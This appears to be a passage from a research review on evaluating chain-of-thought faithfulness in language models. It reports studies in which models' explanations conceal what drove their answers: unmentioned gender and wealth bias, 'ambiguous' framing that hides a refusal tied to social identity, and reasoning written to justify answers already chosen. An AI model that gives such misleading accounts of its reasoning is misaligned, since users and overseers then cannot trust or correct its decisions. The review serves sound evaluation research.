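Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

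| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answer after the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps therefore constrained the answer more on tasks the model found harder. The same trend appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and within MMLU, where the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. A DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason was much less likely to follow the mistakes, so a low score can also mean that a model is good at recovering from errors.

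Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to the task and 0.8% to the type of mistake. The second figure probably understates how much the type matters. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, but misleading text did so at most 24.2% of the time. Their calculation adds the two factors one after the other, so the split can depend on which is added first.

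Larger models may depend less on their written reasoning because they contain more knowledge. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that, within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the final answer could be decoded more accurately at the start of the reasoning in larger models than in smaller ones.

The format of the reasoning also affects test results. In one experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model solved 6% of problems from the question alone and 58% when it also saw the correct steps without a final answer. When the same steps ended with a false answer, accuracy fell to 28%, and the model copied the false answer 63% of the time. A test that corrupts the final line may therefore measure how much the model copies that line more than how much it depends on the steps.

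### Checking the tests against human labels

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several tests with human judgements from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025). That benchmark counts reasoning as unfaithful if the model composed it to justify an answer it had already reached, or if the steps have no real connection to the question or the answer. The annotators labelled the reasoning unfaithful for 14% of correct answers and 45% of wrong answers.

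One of the tests removes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability, much as removal tests do with words. If the test worked, faithful reasoning would usually score higher than unfaithful reasoning, but it did so in only 35% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for reasoning labelled faithful and 0.405 for reasoning labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a justification for an answer chosen in advance fails without the step.

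Asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the reasoning worked better. It ranked such pairs correctly 83% of the time when the answers were correct, but only 68% of the time when they were wrong.

Differences in accuracy also distort comparisons based on human labels. With the rates above, a model with 90% accuracy would have unfaithful reasoning in 17% of cases and a model with 50% accuracy in 29%, even if both had the same rate of unfaithful reasoning on correct answers and the same rate on wrong ones. This makes more accurate models look more faithful, the opposite of the bias in the removal test. Some of the bias may come from the labelling, because annotators could probably see whether an answer was right.

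### Estimating the effect of concepts over many questions

When GPT-3.5 compared a male and a female applicant for a nursing job, it preferred the woman in 74% of trials. After the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method:

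1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages, and gives each one a category, such as behaviour or identity.
2. The helper rewrites the question to remove one concept or change its value.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the average difference between the answers to the original and altered questions.
4. The helper records how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.
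5. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these mention rates.

For concept C in question x, the effect is:

Effect of C = average over altered questions x′ of KL(answers to x′ ‖ answers to x)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and larger the more they differ.

A question may contain only three or four concepts, too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions in two ways. They first assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. Gender, for example, might matter about equally in several job comparisons but favour different applicants. They then assume that the correlations for individual questions vary around a common average. This second assumption pulls each question's estimate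 towards the average, which serves as the score for the whole data set.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, then asks who is generally incompetent. The results were:

| | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
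| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

For GPT-4o, the correlation from these three rows alone is −0.50, and pooling raised it to −0.34. Claude's three effects are equal to two decimal places, so its rows contain almost no information about the correlation. Claude's score of 0.45 probably comes largely from other questions.

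The scores for whole data sets, with 90% intervals, were:

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) |
| Medicine | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

Each data set contributed only 30 questions, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The patterns behind the scores are more useful. On the social bias questions, both GPT models' explanations regularly mentioned behaviour and left out identity, regardless of how much each affected the answers. Some of GPT-4o's explanations described a question as ambiguous when the model had apparently declined to choose because the question mentioned social identity. GPT-3.5 had the highest score, but its explanations more often hid a social bias, which may be worse.

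This method doesn't penalise a model for wrong answers, because it compares the explanations with changes in the model's own answers. It also partly accounts for length, since the correlation stays the same if longer explanations raise every concept's mention rate by the same amount. But if the explanations mention every concept every time, the mention rates don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

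### Giving the model a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested faithfulness metrics by controlling the reason for a model's answer. Suppose they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A metric passes if it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score.

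They tested seven metrics on four tasks with Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the share of pairs that five of the metrics got right on two of the tasks:

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Add mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
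| Paraphrase it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Compare SHAP values for answer and reasoning | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On factual questions, replacing the reasoning with dots usually identified the right explanation for Qwen but the wrong one for Gemma. A difference between the two models' scores on this metric would therefore not show which one explains itself better. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, though significantly so in only five. The researchers found no consistent effect of model size on how well the metrics worked across Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

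The test that inserts a random word into the input got none of the pairs right. But it gives only a pass or a fail, and ties count as failures here.

Some edits also failed. On an analogy task, the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability less than half the time, so results from that task are little help in judging the metrics. In the main experiments, the researchers put the new facts in the prompt and supplied the explanations themselves. They therefore tested the metrics on known reasons, but under simpler conditions than when a model explains its own answer.

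*CASE* (2026) nevertheless uses cutting the reasoning short and replacing it with dots as its main tests, citing Zaman and Srivastava as having found them among the most reliable. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Gemma, unless *CASE* relies on a different version of the study. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training a model to do better on one metric did not always improve the others, which is another reason to use several metrics.

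### Are larger models more faithful?

Siegel and colleagues compared 75 models from 13 families. Within each family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC, a measure that accounts for explanation length. But F-AUROC also rose with accuracy, and the main analysis doesn't separate the effects of size and accuracy.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a success rate 12 percentage points higher, after adjusting for data set, model family and prompt. The study didn't adjust for accuracy, which could matter a lot. A model that understands the task can write an edit that changes the correct answer, then give the new correct answer, without any special knowledge of itself.

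Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help other models predict what a model will do. The predictor sees the model's answer to one case, such as a patient with possible heart disease, and predicts its answer for a similar patient. It does this with and without the explanation:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

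If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.30, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points it could have risen. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains for 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Gains rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family and generally in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

The formula adjusts for how predictable a model is without its explanation, but not for how much its answers vary at random. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B had almost equal gains, 0.356 and 0.349. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a gain of only 0.778 for Qwen, and 0.910 for Gemma. Qwen therefore achieved 46% of its possible gain and Gemma 38%, so the near tie depends on the choice of scale, as comparisons can with AOPC.

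They also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanation produced a larger gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but the substitute explanations provided about 90% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that another capable model could have given.

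The main comparisons differ in what they hold constant:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Length of explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer with and without reasoning (Bentham and colleagues) | Cannot be separated from the score | Not relevant | No sound ranking of models |
| Larger and smaller models, F-AUROC (Siegel and colleagues) | Not adjusted | Adjusted | Larger models score higher |
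| Larger and smaller models, normalised gain (Mayne and colleagues) | Adjusted only for predictability | Not adjusted in the main results | Clear trend only in some open families |
| Own and borrowed explanations (Mayne and colleagues) | Same answer for both | Not adjusted in the main results | Own explanation slightly better |

The advantage of a model's own explanation is the least likely to be due to differences in accuracy, because both explanations accompany the same answer. The advantage of larger models remains after adjusting for length, but none of these studies shows that it remains after adjusting for both length and accuracy. The collection of 75 models could help settle this, because models of similar size from different families often differ in accuracy. Researchers could use those differences to test whether size still predicts F-AUROC among equally accurate models.
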